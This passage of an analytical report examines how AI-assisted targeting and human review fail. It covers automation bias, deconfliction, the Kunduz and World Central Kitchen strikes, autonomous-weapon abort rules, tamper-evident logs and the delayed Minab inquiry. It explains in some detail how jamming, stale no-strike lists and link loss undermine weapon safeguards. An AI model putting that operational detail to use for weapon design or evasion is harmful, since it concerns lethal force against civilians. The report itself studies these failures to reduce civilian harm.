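If the officers' figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list were wrongly marked. The list was a pool of possible targets, so this isn't a count of wrongful strikes. The check the officers described wouldn't have removed many errors. They said the people wrongly marked included men who shared a militant's name, relatives, and police and civil defence workers whose communications resembled militants'. If a quarter of the wrongly marked people were women and the check caught all of them, the share of errors among the people left would fall only from 10% to about 8%.

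The denial and the officers' account disagree about what happened as well as what to call the system. A database that cross-references sources can still produce a list of names, and a rule that analysts must examine each name doesn't show that they did. The officers are anonymous, and neither side has released records of how long analysts spent on names or how often they rejected one. The officers' account is serious evidence of hasty review in at least part of the campaign because it is specific and comes from several people, but it can't establish how common the practice was.

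### Designing a better review

Requiring a second source would address errors that extra reviewers can't see. The source has to be independent of the first, and could be a recent image, a public map or a person who has been to the building. Troops under fire may have only one source, so a workable rule would allow exceptions for immediate self-defence and apply strictly to fixed sites.

Showing the age and origin of the data takes less work, but the warnings on Iranian records and the experiment with pilots suggest that people learn to ignore general alerts. A specific statement, such as "Category assigned in 2013, building not confirmed since", is harder to dismiss and shows the reviewer what to check.

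Another proposal is to require whoever approves a target to give reasons. In a follow-up experiment, *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their accuracy. A text box for reasons may achieve little on its own, because a tired reviewer can paste in an old answer, and a language model that wrote the recommendation can also write the justification. The form should require reviewers to list the evidence they personally checked and the strongest evidence against approving the target.

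If reviewers had to give reasons only for refusing a strike, approving it would be the easier choice. Defense Secretary Hegseth used a similar requirement in a September 2026 memo to speed up the approval of counter-drone equipment. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, which goes to a task force. That approach may suit equipment that troops need urgently, and the memo doesn't govern strikes.

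Limiting the number of targets per reviewer would show how many reviewers careful checking requires. A reviewer who spends 30 minutes on each target can check 16 in an eight-hour shift, so 1,000 targets a day would take 63 shifts. A commander would have to provide that many reviewers, strike fewer targets or openly lower the standard. The limit should count individual buildings and vehicles, because staff could otherwise meet it by listing 40 buildings as one "target".

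Suspending strikes after credible reports of civilian harm can stop the same mistake from happening again. If a faulty rule mislabels 1% of the 1,000 targets struck each day, each day without a suspension adds ten wrongful strikes. Stopping all strikes after every allegation would be impractical, and an enemy could invent allegations to force a pause. A narrower policy would suspend strikes only on targets that share the suspected fault, such as those with the same outdated source, until someone had rechecked them.

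Commanders could also test reviewers by adding known errors to target files during exercises. The share of flawed files that reviewers reject would give a direct estimate of how well the process works, and comparing results at different speeds would show how many targets a person can handle.

### When delay costs lives

Careful review can also lead to deaths if it gives an enemy time to fire first. Suppose a suspected rocket launcher has an 80% chance of being real and is otherwise a civilian lorry. If it is real, it has a 10% chance of firing during a 30-minute review and would kill 20 people. On average, the delay would lead to 0.8 × 0.1 × 20, or 1.6, deaths. If it is a lorry, a strike would kill eight people, and the review would catch the mistake half the time. The review would therefore save an average of 0.2 × 0.5 × 8, or 0.8, lives, half as many as the delay would lose.

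The result reverses if the target is an office building that can't fire at anyone. The review still saves lives, and waiting leads to few or no deaths unless the occupants are about to leave or the attack depends on surprise. A single time limit for every target therefore makes little sense. The school at Minab was a fixed building that planners could have checked days or years earlier.

CSIS makes a broader version of the argument, that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" while Russia learns from using autonomous weapons in Ukraine. It proposes more experiments in American training and exercises, with systematic evaluation of where the software fails. These experiments could go ahead while strict review stays in place in combat, and could show which checks software can safely take over.

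Software may well do some of these checks better than people. It can compare every target with a map of schools, to the same standard at any hour. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that asking whether AI outperforms humans is misleading, because the outcome depends on how the two work together. The flight experiment supports their argument, since a usually reliable aid made its users worse at noticing what it missed. One way to limit this effect is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the software's result, so that the lack of a warning can't reassure them before they have looked. If the judgment and the result differ, the target goes to someone else.

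## Procedures that keep fire away from friendly forces and protected sites

A reviewer may correctly approve a hostile target without knowing that a friendly patrol is 200 m away or that the building next door is a clinic. Armed forces therefore rely on deconfliction, a set of procedures that keep fire away from friendly forces, protected sites and other weapons' paths. At each step, someone checks the planned strike against other information, such as a list of hospitals or a patrol's last reported position. The step fails if the strike details or the other information is wrong, or if the person responsible for the comparison doesn't have both.

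### From the no-strike list to the abort call

Before a strike, staff first compare the target's coordinates with those on the no-strike list. This is a register of places, such as hospitals and schools, that armed forces may not attack unless the places lose their legal protection. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3160.01B* (2015), the American instruction on the subject, covers the nomination, verification and distribution of entries, and changes to their status. Comparing coordinates won't reveal a site that nobody nominated or that is listed at an old address. It can also miss part of a large site. If the list gives a single point for a hospital 200 m long, and staff look only within 50 m of that point, they won't notice that a target at the end of one wing, 90 m away, is part of the hospital.

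Staff then compare the target's position with lines on a map. *JP 3-09*, the American doctrine for joint fire support, defines restrictive fire areas, where some kinds of fire need permission from the headquarters that drew the area, and restrictive fire lines, which separate friendly forces moving towards each other. Boundaries divide the ground between units, and *Appendix G*, from an older US Army manual, bars a unit from firing across one without coordinating with the force on the other side, unless a special measure allows it. A wrong coordinate can put the target on the permitted side of any of these lines. Even when the coordinate is correct, this check doesn't protect a school or a patrol inside the unit's own boundaries, where its commander may fire freely unless a higher headquarters has imposed restrictions.

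Planners reserve blocks of airspace, each with a floor, a ceiling and a period of use, and check that no aircraft's or shell's path crosses another's block. This check leaves out any drone that nobody registered. Time zone mistakes can also make it fail. Afghan local time is four and a half hours ahead of Greenwich, so a planner who enters local time in a field for Greenwich time reserves the airspace four and a half hours late.

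Friendly-position tracking puts GPS reports from vehicles and radios on a shared map, and staff check the target's location against it. The map shows only units that carry a working tracker, so an area that looks empty may still contain allied troops or an aid convoy. Positions also go out of date between reports. A patrol that walks at 1.5 m/s and reports every five minutes can be 450 m from its symbol on the map.

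When aircraft support troops on the ground, a controller with those troops briefs the crew in a fixed format, which a U.S. Marine Corps lesson calls the nine-line brief. The brief includes the target's location and description, and the crew reads the most important items back. An older NATO format in the U.S. Marine Corps' *Close Air Support* requires read-back of only three items. Read-back checks whether the crew copied the brief correctly, so it misses the controller's own errors. It's weaker still for descriptions, because two people can agree on every word of "large compound with an outer wall" while thinking of different compounds.

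Final clearance, the "cleared hot" call, depends on what the controller can see. Fighter Sweep, a military aviation blog, explains that Type 1 control requires the controller to see both the aircraft and the target throughout the attack, while the other two types relax this. A controller who sees neither can only check what the crew says against what other people have said. *Joint Publication 3-09.3*, the American doctrine for close air support, also distinguishes "bomb on coordinate" from "bomb on target". A wrong coordinate can go undetected in the first, while in the second the crew has to find the target and can mistake a similar-looking building for it.

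The last safeguard is the abort call, in which someone who notices that the attack in progress differs from the one they intended tells the crew to stop. The NATO format includes an abort code, which makes it harder for an enemy to fake the call. But the person who notices the error has to know which aircraft is attacking and be able to contact its crew in time.

### The Kunduz hospital, 2015

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130U gunship destroyed the main building of a trauma hospital in Kunduz, northern Afghanistan, run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). The attack did not involve AI. *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (Hickman, 2016), the US military's inquiry, found that neither the crew nor the troops they were supporting knew the target was a hospital. The hospital had been on US Central Command's no-strike list for almost a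 year, and MSF had sent its location to several headquarters as the fighting spread.

The crew didn't have this information. They had taken off 69 minutes early, without the usual briefing, to help troops under fire, and a communications system failed on the way, cutting off some of their exchanges with headquarters. Over Kunduz they moved away from an anti-aircraft threat to a position where their sensors located points on the ground less accurately.

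Their intended target was a government compound that Afghan forces planned to clear. The inquiry reconstructs what happened next:

1. The controller passed the compound's coordinates. The aircraft's sensors pointed at an open field.
2. The crew searched nearby and found a large compound about 300 m away, which was the hospital. They asked whether it was the target. About 15 seconds later the controller said it was, although the American troops couldn't see it.
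3. The navigator reported nine men there. The controller replied that the Taliban held the compound, so the nine were hostile.
4. The aircraft moved directly overhead, where its sensors were more accurate. A crew member entered the coordinates again and saw a different compound, about 400 m north-east of the hospital. This was the real target.
5. The crew asked for a description. The controller described an outer wall, several buildings and an arched gate on the north side. The hospital roughly fitted, and the crew went back to it.
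6. They asked whether to strike the T-shaped building. The controller, relying on an Afghan description, said yes and cleared them to fire.

The second look in step 4 suggests that the coordinates were correct and that the aircraft's earlier position had caused the mismatch. The crew had found the right compound but then switched to one that matched a vague description. One of them complained that the controller was "being very vague". They repeatedly asked him for clarification, but every answer came through him, and he couldn't see the building either.

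Checking the controller's coordinates against the no-strike list would probably not have saved the hospital, because those coordinates were for a different compound 400 m away. The crew needed to measure the position of the building they were aiming at and check it against the list. According to Hickman, no higher headquarters received that building's coordinates until seconds before the crew opened fire.

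The crew fired 211 rounds in 30 minutes, starting at 2:08 a.m. From 2:19, MSF and United Nations staff told several commands that the hospital was under attack. CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* explains that it was unclear at first who was firing, because there was fighting all around the city. The message passed through several headquarters, and the attack stopped at about 2:38, so nearly two-thirds of the firing time came after the first warning. The inquiry counted 30 dead, and MSF later raised the number to 42.

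The military identified 16 service members, including a general, for possible discipline. The measures listed in CENTCOM (2016) included removal from command, reprimands, counselling and retraining. Commanders chose administrative measures because they judged the errors unintentional and took the equipment failures into account. They also had the no-strike list loaded into aircraft systems before take-off, so crews no longer need a radio link to receive it. A crew still has to check the list for the building it's aiming at, not just the one in its orders.

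### The World Central Kitchen strikes, 2024

In Gaza, aid organisations tell the Israeli military where they will be, and the military is supposed to avoid firing on them. On 1 April 2024 Israeli forces killed seven people working for the food charity World Central Kitchen (WCK), whose movements the military had approved in advance. The published findings don't mention AI. The fullest account is the *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel's Response* (DFAT, 2024), which Air Chief Marshal Mark Binskin wrote for the Australian government. Binskin had no power to compel evidence, but he watched 90 minutes of unedited drone video and met the head of the Israeli inquiry.

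The charity sent the Israeli liaison office a detailed route, the vehicles it would use and photographs of its staff. The office translated the plan and passed it to the military's Southern Command. The main order for the delivery dealt mostly with the jetty where the food arrived. The route and the escort vehicles were in a separate annex, which Southern Command distributed some hours later. The details never reached the brigade and the drone operator watching the convoy.

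During the journey, a local guard on one of the trucks fired into the air, and a brigade officer concluded that Hamas was hijacking the aid. The brigade asked the liaison office about the gunmen. The office couldn't reach the convoy, so it called the charity's headquarters in the United States, which sent WhatsApp messages to a worker in Gaza. This exchange apparently continued after the attack began.

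Two safeguards worked for a while. Higher command refused a request to strike the escort vehicles outside a warehouse because they were too close to the aid trucks. The division commander then banned further strikes around aid convoys that night. When three World Central Kitchen (WCK) vehicles drove away, brigade staff decided that the situation had changed and they could now attack. An operator mistakenly thought he had seen a driver put a gun in one of them. The gunmen had driven north in another vehicle.

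Israeli forces hit the three vehicles one after another in about four minutes. Survivors of the first strike ran to the second vehicle, and survivors of the second ran to the third. The drone operators couldn't see the charity's logos on the roofs at night. The brigade fired on the second and third vehicles without identifying them again, and the Israeli inquiry found that this breached procedure. The IDF's *Conclusion of the Investigation Into the Incident* (2024) announced the dismissal of two officers and reprimands for three more.

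Accounts differ on whether the route contributed to the strikes. In August 2026 the military decided not to open a criminal investigation. It explained that the charity had hired armed guards and had not coordinated the route, which led the army to think Hamas had seized the supplies, according to Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Israel slammed for closing probe into killing* (2026). Israel's ambassador to Australia also cited a deviation from the route, FBC News' *Australia summons Israeli ambassador over Gaza aid worker death* reports. But the head of the Israeli inquiry had told Binskin in 2024 that investigators discovered the deviation only later and that it played no part in the strikes. His account of the route is more convincing, because the brigade didn't have the route and so couldn't notice a deviation from it. The guards' guns did contribute, and Binskin concluded that WCK had not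 reported armed guards in its plan.

Binskin proposed reliable real-time communication between aid workers and the liaison office, markings visible at night, and sharing the vehicles' GPS positions with the military. GPS positions would have shown that the vehicles belonged to the charity but not who was inside, so a brigade that suspected a hijacking might still have fired. Someone would also have needed to call the people in the vehicles and hold fire until they answered.

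Israel set up a joint cell to coordinate with aid organisations, but its effect is hard to judge. The Irish Times' *UK, Australia and Canada criticise Israel over Gaza aid convoy killings decision* (2026) quotes the three governments as saying 186 humanitarian workers were killed in Gaza in 2025. That figure doesn't separate workers who had notified the military from those who hadn't.

### Deconfliction among automated weapons

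At Kunduz and in Gaza, people asked questions before they fired, even if they asked the wrong person or ignored the answer. An automated weapon makes only the comparisons its designers built in, and it must store the data for those comparisons or receive it over a link.

Suppose ten drones attack ten trucks and each drone picks a truck at random. On average, they choose only 10 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 6.5 different trucks. The surplus drones arrive at wrecks, and if their software lets them search for another target, they may attack anything that resembles a truck. Engagement-status messages reduce this waste. A drone announces that it has claimed, hit, missed or abandoned a target, and the others choose different ones.

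Such messages need rules for when they fail. Two drones can claim the same truck before either receives the other's message, so the software needs a tie-break, such as letting the lower-numbered drone keep the target. If the drone that claimed the truck crashes, the truck stays reserved until the claim expires. But if the expiry time is short, a second drone may be sent when the first is only late. The second may then arrive after the first has struck, when people may be helping the wounded. The weapon's software would have to include the rule that the Israeli brigade broke, which was to identify each vehicle afresh.

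Most small friendly drones carry no IFF transponder. An automated gun that recognises drones by shape will treat a friendly one as hostile if both sides fly the same commercial model. Commanders can reserve a corridor for their own drones and program the gun to ignore anything inside it. But an enemy drone can then use the corridor, and a friendly drone that wind or jamming pushes out of it loses its protection.

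A weapon that selects its own targets has to be loaded with a no-strike list of protected sites. The list is only as recent as the last load, so a clinic that opened since then may be missing. Even a complete list can fail, because the weapon locates the listed sites relative to its own estimated position. If an enemy jams satellite navigation and that estimate drifts by 200 m, the weapon will misplace every site on the list by 200 m.

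Designers can allow for the drift by making the protected zones larger. In a city with two protected sites per square kilometre, scattered at random, circles with a radius of 150 m would cover about 13% of the area. Adding 200 m for navigation error would increase the radius to 350 m and the coverage to about 54%. A commander who wants to attack a target inside the circles will be tempted to shrink them or switch them off.

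### Limits and abort defaults

The Pentagon's directive already requires autonomous weapons to keep to limits on area and time. These limits work even if the weapon can't recognise a hospital, but the area must be centred on the right coordinates and small enough to exclude protected sites nearby. At Kunduz, a limit of 200 m around the real target would have excluded the hospital, which was about 400 m away, but a limit of 500 m would have included it.

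Time limits reduce the chance that a bus or an ambulance drives into the area after approval. They also restrict how far an outdated order can spread, if its timestamps are right.

Designers still have to choose whether a weapon that loses its link continues, and may miss a cancellation, or aborts, and lets a jammer stop the attack. To compare the two defaults, suppose a force launches 100 weapons, four of which turn out to have been sent at the wrong target. Operators notice all four errors in time to cancel, but a lost link blocks the cancellation:

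| Share of weapons that lose their link | Continue by default: valid targets hit | Continue by default: wrong targets hit | Abort by default: valid targets hit | Abort by default: wrong targets hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96 | 0.2 | 91 | 0 |
| 50% | 96 | 2 | 48 | 0 |
| 80% | 96 | 3.2 | 19 | 0 |

In every row, the abort default gives up 24 attacks on valid targets for each wrong strike it prevents, because there are 96 valid targets for every four wrong ones. Heavier jamming changes the totals but not this ratio. Most of the 24 attacks are only delayed if the targets are buildings that the force can attack again tomorrow, but if the targets are missiles heading for a city, each one that gets through may kill people.

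Aborting when data is missing involves a similar choice. A weapon could be designed to arm only if a no-strike list has been loaded in the last 24 hours. This rule might have kept the Kunduz crew from firing. But the crew took off early because troops were under attack, and the same rule could leave such troops without support.

In Ukraine, jamming is a large part of the reason for automating the end of a drone's flight, so requiring drones to abort whenever they lose their link to the operator would defeat the purpose. A compromise is to let a drone finish its attack if an operator has already chosen the specific target and the link fails within a set time before impact. At 25 m/s, a drone covers the last 500 m in 20 seconds, which leaves little time for the scene to change. If the link fails 3 km out, the drone has two minutes left and should abort.

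The Ukrainian drone companies that spoke to Military Times say an operator makes the final strike decision. Their account fits this compromise but doesn't show how often a drone that lost its link went on to hit something else. A drone that has lost both its link and its lock on the target has no good basis for continuing.

Plans for aborting a strike also need to cover where the weapon will go. A falling bomb has to land, so planners need to choose empty ground within its reach before release. A drone that turns back with a live warhead may approach friendly troops from the enemy's direction, without a transponder, when nobody expects it.

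## Tracing an error to its source after a strike

After a weapon hits the wrong place, investigators may soon know where it landed and who fired it, but they usually need longer to find out which sensor, program, message or person introduced the mistake. Many systems pass on a result and delete the data used to produce it, so the evidence can disappear before an inquiry begins.

### What investigators need

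To follow an error back through the chain, investigators need to know:

- what each component received and sent, and when
- which versions of the target record, the software and any AI model were in use
- what the operator's screen showed
- who changed a record, a setting or a program.

All of this has to date from the time of the strike. Palantir added a checking function to Maven after the Minab strike, so testing today's Maven won't show how the February version behaved. The Los Angeles Times reports that Maven combines more than 150 data inputs and that Palantir employees at US Central Command's headquarters keep it running. An inquiry may therefore need logs from many separate systems, and the record of changes has to include those made by the contractor as well as the military.

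A recording of the screen matters because a database can hold a warning that the display leaves out, as may have happened at Minab. Data records can also miss what people said to each other. The data tapes from the Vincennes, for example, don't show whether anyone read the wrong aircraft's figures to the captain.

### A wrong position in four steps

In an invented example, a drone sees a rocket launcher parked in an orchard. Its position passes through an AI program that merges reports, then a database, then an aircraft crew, who bomb a farmhouse 300 m east of the launcher. Only the east-west position matters here:

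| Time | Component | Position it sent or used | Stated CE90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 05:10:02 | Drone | 12,310 m east | 20 m |
| 05:10:09 | AI merger, version 4.2 | 12,610 m east | 14 m |
| 05:10:15 | Database | 12,610 m east | 14 m |
| 05:31:00 | Crew | 12,610 m east | 14 m |

Satellite imagery later shows that the launcher was at 12,300 m, so the drone's report was accurate to within 10 m. The merger had also received a radar report of a vehicle at 12,910 m. It treated the launcher and the vehicle as one object, averaged their positions, and lowered the error figure as if the two reports were confirmation of the same position.

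Investigators can find this by comparing what each component received with what it sent, and both with the true position. How far they get depends on what the systems kept:

| Evidence that survives | What investigators can establish |
|---|---|
| The database entry alone | The stored position was wrong. The drone, the merger or a person editing the entry could be responsible. |
| The drone's message as well | The drone was right, so the error arose later. |
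| Everything the merger received and sent | The merger combined two vehicles. |
| The model's version, settings and installation record | Version 4.2 repeats the error on the same inputs and version 4.1 doesn't. A technician installed 4.2 the night before. |
| A recording of the crew's screen | The crew could see the merged position but not the drone's original one. |

The systems' clocks also have to agree. Suppose the database logged an analyst's correction at 05:30:40 and the crew released the bomb at 05:31:00. The crew would appear to have ignored the correction, but if the database's clock was 30 seconds slow, the analyst made it ten seconds after the release.

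### Why a single cause misleads

The first error occurred in the merger, and three later failures left it uncorrected. The database accepted a 300-metre jump in a parked launcher's recorded position, a reviewer approved the merged position without opening the drone's image, and the crew didn't notice that their camera showed a farmhouse instead of an orchard. Avoiding any one of these four errors would have kept the bomb from hitting the farmhouse.

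The first error isn't necessarily the best one to fix, either. If the merger makes such a mistake once in 1,000 targets and each of the three checks independently misses 20% of them, the crew bombs a wrong place about eight times in a million targets (0.001 × 0.2³). Halving either the merger's error rate or the share of mistakes that any one check misses cuts that to four, and a better camera display may cost less than a better model.

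Sometimes correcting one failure would not have prevented the destruction. Suppose an old record also listed the farmhouse as a barracks, so a second aircraft was due to bomb it a minute later. Correcting only the merger or only the record wouldn't have saved the farmhouse. Investigators who look only for failures whose removal would have prevented the destruction would then find no cause. They should also ask which failures were enough on their own to cause it.

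Officials involved in the Minab inquiry described smaller decisions that added up, rather than one catastrophic one. That is plausible, given how many people could have corrected the record. It is also convenient for an institution, because a long list of small failures can leave nobody answerable for any of them. A useful report would name the office that was supposed to prevent each failure.

Santoro (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?*, proposes that every inquiry should evaluate both the data and the system that used it. An inquiry could then not close with a finding of "outdated intelligence" until someone had examined the software. He classes Minab as a failure of data, because a person reading the same record would have made the same mistake. But some staff expected Maven to flag stale records. That fault lay in how people and software worked together, and it could fit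 neither of his two categories.

### Signed messages and tamper-evident logs

A digital signature lets a receiver detect changes to a message. The sender's computer calculates a code from the message and a secret key, and the receiver checks the code with a matching public key. Changing even one digit of the coordinates makes the check fail. In the example, a signed report would be strong evidence that the drone sent 12,310 m.

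When a gateway translates a message from one data link to another, it has to rewrite the message, which invalidates the sender's signature. The gateway could attach the signed original and sign its own translation, so that investigators can compare them. A signature shows which device sent a message and that nobody changed it, but not that the position in it is correct. The GPS receiver at Sayyd Alma Kalay could have put a valid signature on the wrong position.

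Logs need similar protection, because the people who run a system may have a reason to edit its history. In a tamper-evident log, software gives each entry a fingerprint, *h*, which it calculates from the entry's text and the previous entry's fingerprint:

*hₙ* = *H*(*entryₙ*, *hₙ₋₁*)

*H* is a function whose output changes unpredictably if any part of the input changes. Altering entry 50 therefore changes its fingerprint and every later one. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate all these fingerprints, so an outside office should hold copies of them. If the office receives the latest fingerprint every hour, nobody can secretly rewrite entries more than an hour old. The log still won't show events that nobody recorded.

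The US Defense Department made "traceable" one of its five ethical principles for AI in 2020. The principle calls for transparent and auditable methods, data sources and documentation. NATO's 2021 AI strategy has a similar principle, "explainability and traceability". Neither principle specifies which messages to log or how long to keep them, so a project could document its model thoroughly and still be unable to reconstruct one strike. More specific guidance on AI data security, published by the US National Security Agency and allied agencies in May 2025, recommends digital signatures and a signed, append-only record of changes to data. But it is general advice, not a binding technical standard for targeting systems.

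### Recorders and replay

A missile usually destroys any record it carries. It could carry a crash-proof recorder like an airliner's, but the recorder would add weight and the enemy might find it first. The missile could instead send its record by radio while it flies. One 1 kB status message per second adds up to 1.2 MB over a 20-minute flight, whereas video at 4 Mbit/s adds up to 600 MB. A compromise is to send status messages throughout the flight and one picture when the missile selects its target. A 100 kB picture takes four seconds to send over a 200 kbit/s link. If jamming cuts the link, the record won't cover what the missile then does on its own.

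If the inputs, the model and its settings survive, investigators can rerun the model, changing one thing at a time. In the example, they could remove the radar report and see whether the merged position returns to 12,310 m. This isolates the cause of an error more clearly than asking a crew what they would have done with different information.

Some models can give different outputs for the same input. Language models often generate words partly at random, and chips can produce slightly different results when they add the same numbers in a different order. If a model repeats an error in 30 of 100 replays, investigators learn that it is prone to that error, but not why the error occurred before the strike. The log therefore has to keep the original output as well. An agent that chooses its own sensors is even harder to replay, because during the replay it may request an image that nobody took.

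Santoro warns that it may be impossible to reconstruct an opaque model's reasoning after a lethal strike. Investigators can often locate a fault without that reconstruction. If the merger received two correct reports of different vehicles and sent one wrong position, the fault lies in the merger. But they need to understand more about what happened inside it before they can say when the error will recur.

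Secrecy can block even the simple comparison. A supplier may treat its model as a trade secret or delete old versions, so the contract should require it to keep copies of every version used and let government investigators run those copies. An engineer who could recognise a radar fault may also lack clearance to see the classified intelligence that the merger combined with the radar data.

### Reporting without blame

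Someone catches most errors before they lead to a wrong strike, and these near misses are useful evidence if people report them. Analysts have little reason to report them if doing so can end their careers. In American civil aviation, NASA collects confidential reports from pilots and controllers, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. A similar system for targeting could collect analysts' reports of wrong labels, swapped tracks and ignored warnings, with no protection for deliberate or reckless acts.

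The number of reports means little without the number of targets. Twelve reports of merged vehicles are much more alarming among 1,000 targets than among 100,000. Santoro calls this the "denominator problem" and writes that almost nobody measures how often AI systems had the opportunity to cause harm. A rise in reports can also mean people have become more willing to report errors.

After a fatal strike, witnesses may speak more candidly if their statements are kept confidential, but the families of those killed have a claim to an explanation. The US Air Force handles this conflict in aircraft accidents by running two investigations. A safety board can promise witnesses confidentiality, and a separate board gathers its own evidence for a public report.

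### The unreleased report on Minab

US Central Command (Centcom) carried out the Minab strike, and its commander ordered the inquiry into it. Cohen (2026) reports for CNN in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* that the findings reached Centcom in April. A US official told Cohen that the command then needed to look further because the failures went back years. In September, people involved in the inquiry said the report was nearly complete, but in October the Pentagon still described the investigation as ongoing.

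Centcom also left out the third stage of the standard damage assessment. Staff had finished the first two stages within a week of the strike, and these indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Nobody had ordered this review by early July. The US official said the inquiry was meant to replace it and had to be independent of any agency with a role in the strike. That is a reasonable concern about the DIA, which maintains the target database, but one of Cohen's sources said both reviews could have gone ahead at the same time.

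*Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, the Jerusalem Post's summary of Cohen's story, includes another explanation for the delay, though it rests on one anonymous source's account of other people's motives. The source said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of June 2025, when a DIA assessment undercut President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities.

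The secrecy may have done harm during the war. Cohen's sources said Centcom let only a handful of officers see what the witnesses had told investigators, although the information could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes avoid mistakes. If other planners also expected Maven to flag old records, they needed to know in March that it might not.

Officials planned to hold the report until after November's midterm elections, and it still doesn't appear to be public. The military published its Kunduz inquiry, with deletions, less than seven months after the attack, and the Navy took a year to publish its Gettysburg inquiry. Another inquiry from the Iran war, into a drone strike that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait, isn't public either, but the Army briefed the soldiers' families in November, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian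 drone strike*. The Dutch public also waited years, learning only in 2019 that their country was responsible for a 2015 strike in Iraq that killed at least 70 civilians, according to ProPublica's *Empty Seat*.

### Congress's attempts to obtain it

Both chambers of Congress have tried to force the report's release through the annual defense policy bill. The House Armed Services Committee's version requires the Pentagon to send the committee the report within 30 days of completing it. The committee's Democrats list this requirement among their priorities that the committee adopted. But the 30 days don't start while the Pentagon calls the investigation ongoing.

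The Senate version avoids that problem by withholding money. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth could spend no more than 25% of his travel funds until he submitted unredacted investigations of Minab and several other strikes, with their supporting documents, according to Associated Press' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). A milder version has a poor record. The previous year's bill, described in Military Times' *House passes defense policy bill that pushes boat strike video release* (2025), withheld 25% of his travel budget until he handed over unedited video of strikes on boats, but senators were demanding such video again in June 2026.

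Neither provision guarantees that the public will see the findings, because both send them to Congress. Twenty-five senators asked on 13 July for an unclassified version for the public as well, and questioned whether the intelligence and targeting databases could exchange data (Güldoğan, 2026, *US Democratic senators demand Pentagon release investigation into deadly Iran school strike*). The next day, Senate Democrats blocked the defense bill over the war (CBS News, 2026, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*). The House passed its version 216 to 212 later that month (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*).

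Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), a briefing from 17 November, lists the final bill among the work Congress still had to negotiate and pass after the elections. Defense Daily's *Kaine* quotes Senator Tim Kaine as expecting it to "get resolved at the same time" as the Pentagon's budget. President Trump has said that his $1.5 trillion defense request "cannot be cut", according to a news summary published alongside Defense Daily's *Navy Nominations Clear Committee, Top Two Excluded From En Bloc Vote*. Disclosure therefore depends partly on a dispute about military spending. The Democrats, who will control both chambers from January, have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon and could demand the report separately if the provisions fail.

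### Fewer people to investigate

The Pentagon has also lost most of the staff who specialised in learning from such strikes. Its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to an unreleased Pentagon report described in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). The centre scrapped a database of civilian-harm records and began developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. Officials told Turse that the Pentagon prevents the remaining staff from investigating major incidents such as Minab.

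The lack of a shared database makes it harder to notice when several strikes had the same fault. An AI assistant might help nine people read more reports, but it would repeat an old mistake if it relied on the target record that caused the strike. The Pentagon still publishes totals of civilian deaths, and CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) gives its count for 2025. A total can't show whether the deaths were caused by a bad coordinate, an old record or a faulty model.

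Hegseth made the cuts against senior officers' advice, according to *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026). Another version of the story, ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026), describes an early 2025 poll that offered commanders three levels of cuts. Nine chose the mildest, which would have removed 65% of the staff, and two rejected all three. Centcom asked to keep its whole team of 16 and warned in a memo of "an increased risk of target misidentification". The Los Angeles Times puts the team at ten before the cuts, so the two figures may be from different dates or include different posts.

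The memo is better evidence than later criticism because Centcom wrote it before the Minab strike. In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), officials say the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the past year, but nobody can test that. Allam also reports that the administration fired inspectors general, who investigate departments from within. The Pentagon may now restore part of the civilian-harm programme. To trace errors, the new staff would need access to the targeting logs and permission to investigate strikes like Minab, which the present staff don't have.

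## Who is responsible in law and ethics

Complete logs could show who mislabelled a target and who approved it, but someone would still have to decide whether those people broke the law. Under the law of war, a person's responsibility depends mainly on what they knew and what they did to find out. That makes it hard to punish anyone when several offices each held part of the information, whether or not they used AI.

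### The duties to verify and to cancel

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. Under Article 52, if it is unclear whether a school or a house is in military use, the attacker must presume that it isn't.

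"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including the military ones. Soldiers under fire can't wait for a new satellite image, but planners who have had a building on file for years can. Courts also judge a commander on the facts as they appeared at the time. In 1948 an American tribunal acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway, because he had honestly, though wrongly, believed that Soviet troops were about to follow him. That principle gives much less protection to people who didn't look at the evidence than to people who misread it.

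The duty to cancel an attack depends on who knows about the mistake. The crew at Kunduz kept firing while warnings passed through several headquarters. A crew can't act on a warning it hasn't received, so armed forces can only meet this duty if warnings reach the crew quickly.

More than 170 states have joined the Protocol. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, so it doesn't bind either of them as a treaty. Customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty, contains similar duties. Woodcock and Dorsey point to the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, which also covers precautions in attack. The United States has disputed some details of the Protocol, and it accepted a presumption of civilian status only in the manual's 2023 revision. But it accepts that attackers must take feasible precautions, so the argument over Minab is mostly about whether American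 staff met the duty to verify.

### What each charge requires

| Who | Main legal route | What an accuser must prove | Main difficulty if software passed on an old label |
|---|---|---|---|
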